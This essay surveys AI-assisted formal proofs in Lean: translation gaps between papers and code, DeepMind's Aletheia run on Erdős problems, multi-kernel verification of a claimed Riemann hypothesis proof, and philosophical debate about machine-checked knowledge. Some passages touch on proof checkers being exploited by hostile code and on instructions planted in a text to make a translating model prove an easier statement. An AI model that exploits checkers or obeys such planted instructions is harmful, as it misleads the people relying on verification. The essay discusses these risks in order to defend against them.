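The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. The function *F* is a sum of waves, and each derivative of *F* that can be bounded tightens the bound on high-frequency waves by another factor of the frequency. Taking *m* derivatives of the result uses up *m* of these factors, and undoing *N* uses up one more. Starting with *m* + 4 leaves three, so a wave of frequency *r* contributes at most about 1/*r*³. In two dimensions the number of waves with frequency near *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so together they contribute about 1/*r*², and the sum over all frequencies is finite.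 The Lean proof uses a ready-made lemma that leaves four factors, though three are enough. The paper's count therefore looks correct, although Lean has not checked it.

The second example comes from a proof that two solutions must have the same velocity. The paper bounds a term involving pressure by the size of the difference between the two velocities in a limited region. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and the known relation between the two quantities does not turn one bound into the other. The proofs also differ, since the paper cites a theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof needs only an easier special case of that theorem, combined with another standard inequality.

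Bastounis and colleagues describe comparing the two proofs by hand as delicate and very time-consuming. When they told GPT-6 Astra which lemma or bound worried them, it reported the mismatch in a little over three minutes each time, with references to the paper and the code. A person can check those references, so a model that is often wrong could still be useful for this job.

If the final Lean statement accurately expresses the prize problem and the kernel checked the proof correctly, then blow-up occurs even if the paper contains errors. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the prose proof is wrong. Their two examples concern intermediate steps, which give no reason to think that the final statement is a mistranslation.

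They do establish that Lean has not verified the paper as written. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether blow-up is possible, but anyone who uses the paper's four-derivative estimate in their own work is relying on prose that nobody has formally checked, and needs to go through the argument or find a referee who has. OpenAI describes the repository as formalising "the results presented in" the paper, which readers could easily take to cover every numbered estimate.

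Bastounis and colleagues also make a more general claim, that faithful translation of mathematics into Lean is harder than any computational problem. They argue that a phrase such as "the least *n* for which this equation has no solution" may or may not pick out a number, and no program can decide this for every equation. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. A translator can write the number's existence into the formal text as a condition that somebody must prove, without settling whether the number exists. The theorem also rules out a method that works for every text, but a reader normally has only one paper to check.

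### 700 Erdős problems

A Google DeepMind study gives some idea of how often correct proofs answer the wrong question. The mathematician Paul Erdős left well over a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave the 700 problems that the site then listed as open to Aletheia, a system built on the model Gemini Deep Think (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose and used a language model, not Lean, to pick out those that might be right.

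| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems on the site's open list | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |
| New | 4 |

Twelve of the 212 answers were ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended, and removing them left 200. Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a problem that Erdős had not meant to pose, and many of these solutions were trivial.

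Of the 200 graded answers, 187 failed to answer the question Erdős intended, but 50 of those correctly proved the statement as Aletheia understood it. Suppose someone had formalised each answer with that statement and run a flawless proof checker. The checker would have accepted 63 proofs: those 50 and the 13 that answered the intended question. Measured against the intended questions, its false-accept rate would have been 50 in 187, or 27%, and only about one in five accepted answers would have been right. A stronger model would turn some of the 137 flawed answers into valid proofs, but that would not help if it misread the questions in the same way.

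Most of the misreadings came from ambiguous terms. The word "convolution" can refer to two different ways of combining sequences, and nobody had given Aletheia the conventions used on Bloom's site. In other cases, the site or Erdős himself had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. For problem 75, Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution, and the site had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers. The team learned that Erdős had misstated his own problem in that paper only after consulting outside experts. Comparing the formal statement with the published text would not have caught the error, because it was in the published text.

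The checking took two rounds, and the paper credits 18 of its 24 authors with mathematical contributions. Most of the people who made the first pass were not experts in the relevant fields, and they worked quickly, accepting that some of their judgements might be unreliable. This left 27 candidates, which specialists on the team examined carefully, asking outside experts when they could not tell whether a correct solution was new. The grading was somewhat subjective. Of the five mathematicians who assessed Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051, four accepted it and one rejected it because an important step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without giving details. They still disagreed after arguing about it, so the paper prints a solution from a different run.

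The longest and hardest part of the work, unexpectedly for Feng and colleagues, was checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. At one stage they counted nine new solutions. Further searches, and comments from experts before and after publication, reduced this to four. The other nine of the 13 problems already had published solutions. Aletheia found the published solutions to five of these and solved the other four itself. One of those four, problem 397, is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The answer to another was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently made without knowing that it solved an Erdős problem.

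The team's experts judged that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and some are at the level of student exercises. Somebody who asks for a solution to an open problem usually wants one that is new and of some interest, but a proof checker doesn't test for either quality.

### How to check a formal statement

The most direct method is for an expert to read the formal statement. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate step from checking the proof, with its own verdict. Reading the statement is often much less work than reading the proof. An earlier OpenAI release, from August, contains 249 pages of mathematics, but according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the release gives the exact name and location of the Lean statement for each of its twelve main results. A reader can check the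 translation by going straight to those twelve statements and the definitions behind them. The effort depends mostly on how many new definitions a statement needs, which is why the zeta function takes nine lines and the finite simple groups take thousands.

Reusing definitions that other people have already examined reduces this effort. Experts check what goes into Mathlib, and an error in a basic definition there would cause problems in thousands of later proofs. Lean applies this principle to its public leaderboard for AI formalisation by preferring problems that need only Mathlib's existing definitions and perhaps a page of additions. Reviewers also look at each new problem. However, a mistake in a shared definition would affect everything built on it, and even a sound definition can cause errors when used in the wrong place. For example, the function that returned 0 for the least element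 of an empty set comes from Mathlib and behaves as documented.

*Sanity lemmas* catch some of these mistakes. They are simple facts that ought to follow if a definition is right, and Lean can check their proofs. In the example with the empty set, the obvious lemma is that at least one number satisfies the condition, and anyone who tried to prove it would discover the problem. For the smallest of the sporadic groups, one could prove that the group in the code is simple and has 7,920 elements, which would confirm that it is the right group because there is only one simple group of that size. Trying to prove things that ought to be hard also helps, because if a model proves a famous conjecture in three lines, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the statement.

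Language models can do much of this work, since Lean checks the proofs they find. People still have to decide which lemmas a correct definition should satisfy. A few lemmas seldom determine a definition as completely as in the case of the 7,920 elements, so they usually make a mistake less likely without ruling it out.

Relying on models to judge meaning as well has gone badly at least once. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, relying mainly on other models to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' responses. The project claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy went through them and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had succeeded only on results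 already in Mathlib. Programs that score how well a formal statement matches its source can help reviewers decide where to look first, but Jiang and colleagues point out that a good score does not establish that the two mean the same thing.

A last method is to have a model that has not seen the original translate the formal statement back into English, so that a person can compare the two versions. Bastounis and colleagues object that this only moves the problem, because the return translation may be unfaithful too. Their objection is strongest for long proofs. For a statement of a few lines, the comparison is quick and exposes missing conditions and swapped concepts, such as "prime" where the original had "odd". But it is poor at exposing ambiguity, because an ambiguous word can remain in both translations. Given the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, a model may well write that no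 natural numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy the equation when *n* is at least 3. A reader who starts counting the natural numbers at 1 would not notice that the formal statement also allows 0.

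## How the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was an archive of Lean code in 14 parts. He published no paper with it, only a four-page note that described the argument in fragments. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge had also drafted a prose version with Claude, but chose not to publish it. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a referee about a century to read at ten pages every working day.

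Eight days earlier, on Xena, Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask before believing a Lean proof, especially if an AI wrote the code. Torres (2026) summarises them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean by the theorem? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Does the proof pass only because of a kernel bug? The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four questions in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and certified the proof as correct.

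### Is the statement right?

The Riemann zeta function begins as an endless sum,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here *s* is a complex number, a point in a plane whose horizontal coordinate is its real part. The sum converges to a finite value when the real part is greater than 1, and the function extends smoothly to every other point except *s* = 1 in exactly one way. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathlib's definition, with its conditions reordered and "if … then" written as arrows, is equivalent to this line.

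```
∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is 0 at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The formula has *n* + 1 because *n* can be 0. Zeta is undefined at 1, but Lean's version has to return a value there, and the condition *s* ≠ 1 keeps that value from affecting the statement.

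All this depends on `riemannZeta` being defined correctly. In March 2023, David Loeffler told Lean's Zulip chat that he had formalised the extension of the function, and the equation linking its values at *s* and 1 − *s*, in about 800 lines. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work that followed, including the formal statement of the hypothesis and a proof of Dirichlet's theorem, which says that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes if its first term and its step have no common factor. These results help to check the definition. The definition is also older than the proof, so Alpöge and Claude could not have shaped it to suit their argument.

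Another test came from the proof itself. Maier reports that it has been possible to combine it with an existing formalisation to obtain Robin's inequality. For every whole number *n* above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of *n* is less than

*e*^γ · *n* · ln(ln *n*),

where *e*^γ is about 1.781. Mathematicians already knew that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It doesn't mention complex numbers, so a reader can judge its meaning without studying Mathlib's zeta function, and a version of the hypothesis that was accidentally too weak would not have been enough to derive it.

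Alpöge's archive has four more main theorems, which extend the claim to Dirichlet *L*-functions. These functions are related to zeta and are used to study the primes in sequences like the one above. Mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" to mean the claim for a much larger family of functions, and the proof does not cover the rest of it.

### Does the code compile?

Buzzard knew from experience that this question can be hard to answer. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. He put it in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his computer, because unknown code can delete files, but the computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing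 about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

The Riemann archive is larger still. It takes 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, had compiled all 175,187 modules (files of Lean code) without an error by 16:43 UTC on release day. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, because an altered copy could have changed what the theorem meant (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Within a day, dozens of people had reported successful builds that led to the same exported proof.

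### Does it prove that very statement?

A file can compile and contain a theorem called `riemannHypothesis` without proving the hypothesis. Its author might have redefined a symbol so that the theorem states something else, or added an extra axiom. To rule out redefinition, volunteers wrote a *challenge* file that imports only Mathlib and contains the five main statements with `sorry` in place of their proofs. Two independent tools then compared this file with Alpöge's archive: comparator, and a new comparison mode in con-leche, the kernel that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Both confirmed that the archive proves exactly Mathlib's statement.

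The five theorems depend only on the three axioms that ordinary mathematics in Lean uses. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick a member from any nonempty collection, and the third lets it treat things as equal once they have been grouped together as equivalent. Sutherland found 15 axioms in the whole environment, all from Lean's own core, so the archive had added none.

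### Do independent kernels accept it?

Hostile code in a Lean file could tamper with a checker running alongside it, so Sutherland exported the proof as non-executable data, as comparator does. The 61.6 GB export contains every definition and proof term that the theorems need.

Lean had to run the suspect code to produce the export, but this does no harm, because the export is only a candidate proof. If hostile code altered it, the kernels would receive either an invalid proof, which they should reject, or a different valid one. The challenge file needs more protection, because hostile code could alter it and change what everyone was checking for. Users of comparator should therefore build the challenge before they compile the solution. Sutherland also confirmed that his copy of the challenge file was identical to one that a separate project had published.

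By 22:05 UTC on 20 November, Sutherland had these results.

| Checker | What it read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187 |
| lean4lean | Compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187, five of them on a second try |
| nanoda | Full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest version | Full export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
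| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean | Full export | Declined |
| Lean's official kernel, in two versions | Full export | Still running |

The five modules that lean4lean did not accept at first contained long calculations that hit its default step limit, and they passed when Sutherland raised the limit. The shipped versions of con-leche and con-ron declined to judge the proof because they did not support one of its data types, so they neither accepted it nor found an error. Running a newer version of con-leche therefore did not override a rejection, though switching versions after an unwelcome result can be a way to seek approval. The official kernel and nanoda had also both accepted the proof before the newer con-leche finished.

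The official kernel was slow on the export because it uses a single thread. Maier found that these runs still had no result on the morning of 22 November, and that Buzzard had said he was waiting for the comparator run that included them. This seems to conflict with the communities' certification of the day before, which lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, though the two accounts may refer to different machines. The official kernel had already accepted every compiled module, so the only result Sutherland still lacked from it was the one for the inert copy.

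Using several kernels was especially worthwhile for this proof because some of its code skips the checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel, as Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had done. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. Kumar's proof did exploit two kernels at once, but con-leche is much harder to exploit because its algorithm is verified. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything being fishy was "approximately zero".

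Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so a model from the family that had helped write the proof also operated the checkers. The verdicts themselves came from the kernels. It would have been a serious weakness if the only evidence had been Claude's report that everything had passed, but Sutherland published the logs, the export and digital fingerprints of the files so that anyone could repeat the runs.

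### What the checking cost

If all threads were busy throughout, con-leche's run would take a single thread about three and a half hours, and nanoda's about 37 hours. Repeating the con-leche run requires a 7.7 GB download and about 50 GB of memory. Most laptops have less memory than that, but machines with enough are easy to rent.

Much less is known about the work that went into finding the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the timeline in Alpöge's note. The timeline covers 41 days, from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November. The con-leche run took about 1/18,000 of that time. A fairer comparison includes the 21 hours of compiling, which makes checking about 50 times faster than finding the proof. Both ratios compare only elapsed time, because the amount of computing Claude used and the number of failed attempts are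 not public. They also leave out Alpöge's years of training and his earlier months of work with Claude.

The checking was quick partly because Loeffler and others had already written the definitions, and Lean's developers had spent the summer and autumn repairing and verifying kernels. Alpöge and Claude had also formalised the argument, which takes an enormous amount of work for a proof of this size.

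A second proof of the hypothesis became public that day without any of this preparation. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written by hand in ordinary mathematical prose. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, and Masullo says it is far from ready. Four days later, long after the Lean proof had been certified, mathematicians were still working through the draft.

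### The 76,000-line version

Volunteers immediately began to shorten Alpöge's archive. Jay reports that automatic tools could remove only about 8% of it by deleting code that the final theorems never used, and that the reduced version never compiled. Dehaye (*News from the front lines of AI disruption*, 2026) records that the community had cut the archive from 17.5 million lines to 13.7 million by 26 November.

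By then Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, had posted a complete rewrite he had made with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, and the original has roughly 230 times as many. A readable edition has about 300,000, plus explanatory comments. With Mathlib already compiled, a mathematician can now build the whole proof from the compact edition in one to two hours on a good desktop computer with 12 cores and 24 GB of memory.

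A rewritten proof has to be checked again, because the check of the original doesn't cover it. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked both the original proof and the compact edition. For the original, he compiled every module, listed the axioms, replayed everything through Lean's kernel and ran nanoda, all without errors. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a more thorough check of the compact edition. Comparator confirmed that it proves the same five statements as the original, and all six kernels accepted it, including the two versions of the official kernel that had been very slow on the original. The run took five hours. Rubinstein's computers did not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland ran comparator with the sandbox and got the same result.

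The short version also makes a hidden exploit less plausible. After the Collatz episode, one worry was that a small trick would be hard to find among millions of lines. A trick in the original would have had to survive a rewrite that removed more than 99% of the code, and it would be easier to find in the remaining 76,000 lines.

### Credit, explanation and exposition

Outsiders can't tell from the Lean certificate how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. The only account is Alpöge's own. He says he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and found the right situation in which to apply them, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. His argument descends from a method of Sergei Stepanov's, which relies on polynomials that are zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive suggestion to imitate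 it with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, and to let the chain's length grow as the square root of the length of the sum over primes under study.

The certificate also does not show why the hypothesis is true. An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three steps. The first uses a lot of modern number theory to show that certain sums over primes stay below a bound on stretches of the number line as far out as one likes. The second shows that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would contradict that bound. The third uses the symmetry of zeta to rule out zeros to the left. The last two steps are well understood, and a kernel has checked them separately with the bound as an explicit assumption, so the difficulty is in the first. Nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof when he released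 it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying a few days after the release that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

People who explain the proof can make mistakes that checking by the kernels won't catch. Two days after the release, Rubinstein posted the second draft of a 265-page guide for number theorists, written with Claude and two other AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems, but reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Rubinstein says so in the guide and lists what remains to be written. An error in the guide would not affect the certified theorem. But a reader who wants to rely on the guide's main inequality has to find the matching result in the Lean code or wait for a proof of the thirteen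 hypotheses.

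## Whether people know a theorem whose proof nobody has read

When the Lean community certified the Riemann hypothesis, nobody had read the proof, and nobody could have read all 17 million lines of it. One question is whether people who believe the theorem because of that certification have good reason to. Another is whether their reason is *a priori*, meaning that it rests on reasoning, as a proof worked through on paper does, rather than on observation or experiment. A third is whether anyone understands why the theorem is true. Philosophers have argued about these questions since 1976, when a computer completed the proof of the four-colour theorem, and they often conflate the three.

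### The four-colour theorem

In October 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed, while colouring a map of the counties of England, that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) describes how Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken later proved that four colours are enough for every map.

Suppose some map needs five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. This map cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, we could shrink that country to nothing, colour the smaller map with four colours, then put the country back and give it a colour its neighbours don't use. Appel and Haken listed 1,834 arrangements of countries and showed, largely by hand, that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed, using more elaborate versions of the shrinking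 argument, that a smallest counterexample could not contain any of them. People could not do this part themselves, because the largest arrangements are surrounded by a ring of 14 countries, which can be coloured with four colours in 199,291 essentially different ways.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof had brought experiment into mathematics. No mathematician had gone through all the cases, and the result of a computer run filled that gap. Anyone who relies on the run has to assume that carefully written programs reliably give true answers, which people can learn only from experience. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians know the theorem, but only *a posteriori*, from experience, and that calling it a theorem changes what "proof" means. Their knowledge must be "qualified by the uncertainty of our instruments, computer and program", he wrote, in a passage quoted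 in the lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*.

Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, illustrate this uncertainty with Intel's early Pentium processors, which got certain divisions wrong. The mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered the fault when errors turned up in his calculations with prime numbers.

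Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that traditional proofs have the same gap. Many contain long calculations, and a reader who accepts such a proof assumes that somebody did the calculations correctly. On this view, calculations by computers and people have the same status, but only because much of traditional mathematics is empirical too.

### Burge's reply

Tyler Burge made a similar comparison in 1998 and drew the opposite conclusion. A mathematician on page 40 of a proof may need a lemma, remember proving it on page 3, and carry on. According to Burge, she infers the next step from the lemma and the reasoning behind it, and memory only keeps that reasoning available. She doesn't need to assume "my memory is reliable", an assumption that would make every long proof depend on a fact about somebody's brain. She doesn't have to test her memory first, though she should stop relying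 on it if she learns that something is wrong with it.

Burge called this kind of warrant an *entitlement*. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Cognition through Understanding* explains that he kept "justification" for cases where a person can give reasons for a belief, whereas someone can have an entitlement without being able to give any. He called memory a resource for rationality, and he counted eyesight as one too when we use it to read a proof. He did not count a thermometer, because trusting one goes beyond reasoning. He did count Appel and Haken's computer, because it carried out reasoning that they had devised. They were therefore entitled to accept its output unless they had grounds for suspicion.

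The comparison with memory is weaker than it looks. Nobody can test their own memory without relying on it at some point, which is a good reason to trust it by default, but people can test computers and have done so for decades. Burge's supporters answer that these tests only show that the machine can do our reasoning for us, and that once it does, the reasoning itself is the ground for believing the theorem. That answer is consistent, but a sceptic can fairly say that the belief still depends on the earlier experience of testing the machine.

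### Opaque models and transparent checkers

Burge also imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A long record of being right would give us reason to believe the genius, but only the kind of reason we have for believing a good weather forecaster. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, argue that language models are in the genius's position. Their argument has five steps.

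1. A person can gain *a priori* knowledge from a program that is *mathematically transparent*, meaning that they understand the procedure and could in principle say at any moment what it is doing. Appel and Haken's program ran for over a month, but at any point they could have said which of the 1,834 cases it had reached and how it was checking it.
2. A trained neural network isn't transparent in this way. Programmers understand how training works, but nobody can state the procedure by which the finished network turns a question into an answer.
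3. A model's word therefore gives only inductive support, however good its record.
4. If the model also writes out a proof in a formal language, a different program, which is transparent, can check every step.
5. When this program accepts the proof, the person knows *a priori* that a correct proof exists, and so that the theorem is true.

To illustrate the third step, Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that has never made a mistake in judging whether a diagram can be coloured with four colours. When run on Appel and Haken's cases, it outputs "yes" for all of them. (Colouring each case isn't quite what the real proof required, but the example still works.) We could tell which diagram the network was processing but not how it reached its answer, so we would have strong evidence for the theorem but no proof. If the network instead produced a counterexample and a person confirmed it by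 hand, that person would have ordinary mathematical knowledge. The last two steps extend this to proofs too long for any person to check.

### Does a proof checker do what people do?

Duede and Davey need the checker to mechanise abilities that people have. Anyone who has learned Lean's rules can check the proof that 3 is odd exactly as the kernel does, and a longer proof only takes more patience. The kernel can mechanise this ability even though it doesn't work as referees do. Tanswell and Berg cite studies in which mathematicians judged a proof by its overall idea, or by whether its tools suited the problem, though eye-tracking studies suggest that they also read line by line.

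It is harder to say whether people understand the programs they actually run. Duede and Davey imagine a checker confirming that inference 15,435 is a correct use of a standard rule. Lean's kernel does more, and before July 2026 its developers would have said that it checked every definition for type errors. They would have been wrong about one rare kind, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture revealed. People can be entitled to trust a checker that might make such mistakes, just as they can be entitled to trust their memory, which is also fallible. But they lose that entitlement once they have a reason for doubt, and the summer's bugs gave one to everybody who followed Lean.

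Trust returned partly because of evidence from experience: repairs, a search for further bugs, and agreement among separately written kernels. Burge's supporters can say that this evidence removes the doubt without becoming the ground for the theorem. Suppose a mathematician hears that her medicine damages memory, then learns that she was taking a placebo. She may again rely on the lemma she remembers, and what she learned about the pills doesn't become a premise in its proof. This reply seems right, but it also suggests that the label "*a priori*" makes little practical difference, since followers of Tymoczko and Burge should both want the repairs and the extra kernels.

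The verified kernel con-leche helps Duede and Davey's case more directly, because it replaces part of the evidence from experience with a mathematical argument that its algorithm never accepts a false theorem. The kernel still depends on the compiler and hardware working correctly.

### The case against machine-written proofs

Tanswell and Berg hold that proofs from language models can never give properly *mathematical* justification, no matter how reliable the models become. An expert's word may give excellent reason to believe a theorem, but it is a different kind of reason from the one a proof gives.

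They support this distinction with the Miller–Rabin test, a quick way to check whether a large number is prime. Each round does a calculation with a randomly chosen number. A number that isn't prime passes a round at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a trillion. Many published proofs are more likely than that to be wrong, yet mathematicians don't count the test as a proof. One explanation is Kenny Easwaran's idea of *transferability*, that a proof should convince an expert who considers only its steps. A written record of the test doesn't do this, because the reader also has to trust that whoever ran it chose the numbers at random.

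Their main argument adapts a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the puzzle, "quus" is an operation that gives the same results as "plus" until the total passes some enormous number, and different results after that. Someone who has seen only smaller sums cannot tell which operation the examples illustrate. A language model also learns from a finite set of examples, so it may have learned a pattern that differs from ours in a case nobody has tried. It might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof. More testing cannot rule this out, because any finite set of results fits many patterns.

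People also learn from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows such divergence to be rare and easy to correct, whereas models are already known to behave erratically. This reply keeps the argument from becoming a general scepticism, but it relies on the past behaviour of models, largely GPT-4 and its predecessors. It therefore weakens as models improve, although the argument was supposed to hold at any level of reliability.

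Tanswell and Berg then consider two repairs. The first is to have a person check the proof, but they think this gives people the job they do worst. They borrow Cory Doctorow's term *reverse centaur* for an arrangement in which a machine produces the reasoning and a person watches for mistakes. Referees know where human authors tend to go wrong, and they assume good faith. A model's mistakes can be anywhere, including in routine passages that no competent author would get wrong, and its fluent style hides them. Staying alert for mistakes also gets harder as they become rarer.

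The other repair is to have a model translate the proof into a formal language and a proof checker examine the result. Tanswell and Berg object that the translation comes from a model with the same weaknesses. If the checker rejects the formal proof, the translation may be at fault. If it accepts, the model may have made the theorem trivial or added an axiom. Someone could also plant an instruction in the text that tells the model to prove something easier. A person would have to examine the formal proof to catch all this, so the reverse centaur problem returns.

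### Which premises hold up

These objections are strong when the question is whether an informal proof is right. A rejection is weak evidence about the informal proof, and the Navier–Stokes comparison showed that even an accepted formal proof may use a different argument. The objections are much weaker when the question is whether a theorem is true and people have examined its formal statement. A model that had learned "quus" would write steps that the kernel rejects, because the kernel uses the library's definition of addition, not the model's. Lean also lists any extra axioms a proof uses. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers wrote the formal statement themselves, using definitions older than the proof, so people had to read only a short text carefully.

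One could also raise Kripke's puzzle about the kernel, since its behaviour so far fits many patterns too. But programmers wrote down the kernel's rules and other people can read them, whereas nobody wrote down what a model learned from its examples.

Tanswell and Berg would therefore need a stronger premise to deny that people know the Riemann hypothesis mathematically, for instance that a proof must be *surveyable*, meaning that one person can take it in and verify it as a whole. They discuss this requirement and point out that it would exclude theorems mathematicians accept. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages by many authors, and no one person has mastered all of it. The requirement would also exclude the four-colour theorem.

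Duede and Davey also have a premise to defend, because a process can be transparent to some people and not to others. Lean's developers may be able to explain what the kernel is doing at each moment, but most mathematicians who run it could not. Read strictly, the argument implies that only a few dozen people have *a priori* knowledge and that everyone else depends on them. Duede and Davey could argue that a community's understanding is enough, but that would be a further claim.

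There is little disagreement about whether the belief is justified. Tymoczko thought that mathematicians knew the four-colour theorem, and under process reliabilism a belief is justified if a reliable check produced it, whatever philosophers call the check. The table shows how the answers to the three issues can differ.

| Belief and its basis | Good reason to believe it? | Is the reason *a priori*? | Does anyone understand why it is true? |
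|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras's theorem, from a proof the believer has followed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The four-colour theorem, from Appel and Haken's program | Yes | Burge: yes. Tymoczko: no | In part |
| The Riemann hypothesis, from running the kernels | Yes | On Duede and Davey's argument, yes. On Tymoczko's, no | Not fully when the proof appeared |
| A theorem, from the word of a model with an excellent record | Yes, on questions like those in the record | No | Possibly nobody |

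### Knowing that and understanding why

The topologist William Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians objected to Appel and Haken's proof because they wanted one that people could understand, though they already believed the theorem. Four years later, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Robin Thomas still described the problem as "not yet fully understood", although he had helped to find a simpler computer proof.

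Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote Thurston in support of a bolder thesis, that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable to mathematicians. They argue that a correct proof may establish something nobody cares about or leave everyone as puzzled as before, while a mistaken one can be productive. Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895 is full of errors, but it founded algebraic topology. One false claim about spheres led him to the Poincaré conjecture, and the work that followed brought four Fields Medals, one of which was declined.

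Weatherall and Wolfson's thesis is about value, and they say they deliberately don't centre it on justification. They accept that an incorrect proof cannot justify a belief by itself. But they claim that mathematicians almost never settle a dispute by formalising the argument, and that a theorem's justification comes from the whole activity of looking for counterexamples and connecting the theorem with other results. That was a fair description in February 2026. In November, mathematicians accepted the Riemann hypothesis within days because of a formal proof, before anyone could explain it.

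They go too far when they say that a proof no human can understand contributes nothing to mathematics. They concede in the same paper that knowing a theorem is true can help when other results depend on it, and the Miller–Rabin primality test is an example. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that the test needs no random numbers if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet *L*-functions. Eric Bach later showed that, under the same hypothesis, the test only has to try every number up to 2(ln *n*)², which for a 300-digit *n* is fewer than a million. Alpöge's archive proves that hypothesis, so a number that passes the test for all of those values is now certainly prime. Mathematicians already had other ways to prove that a number is prime, but this test became a proof without anybody having to understand why the hypothesis is true.

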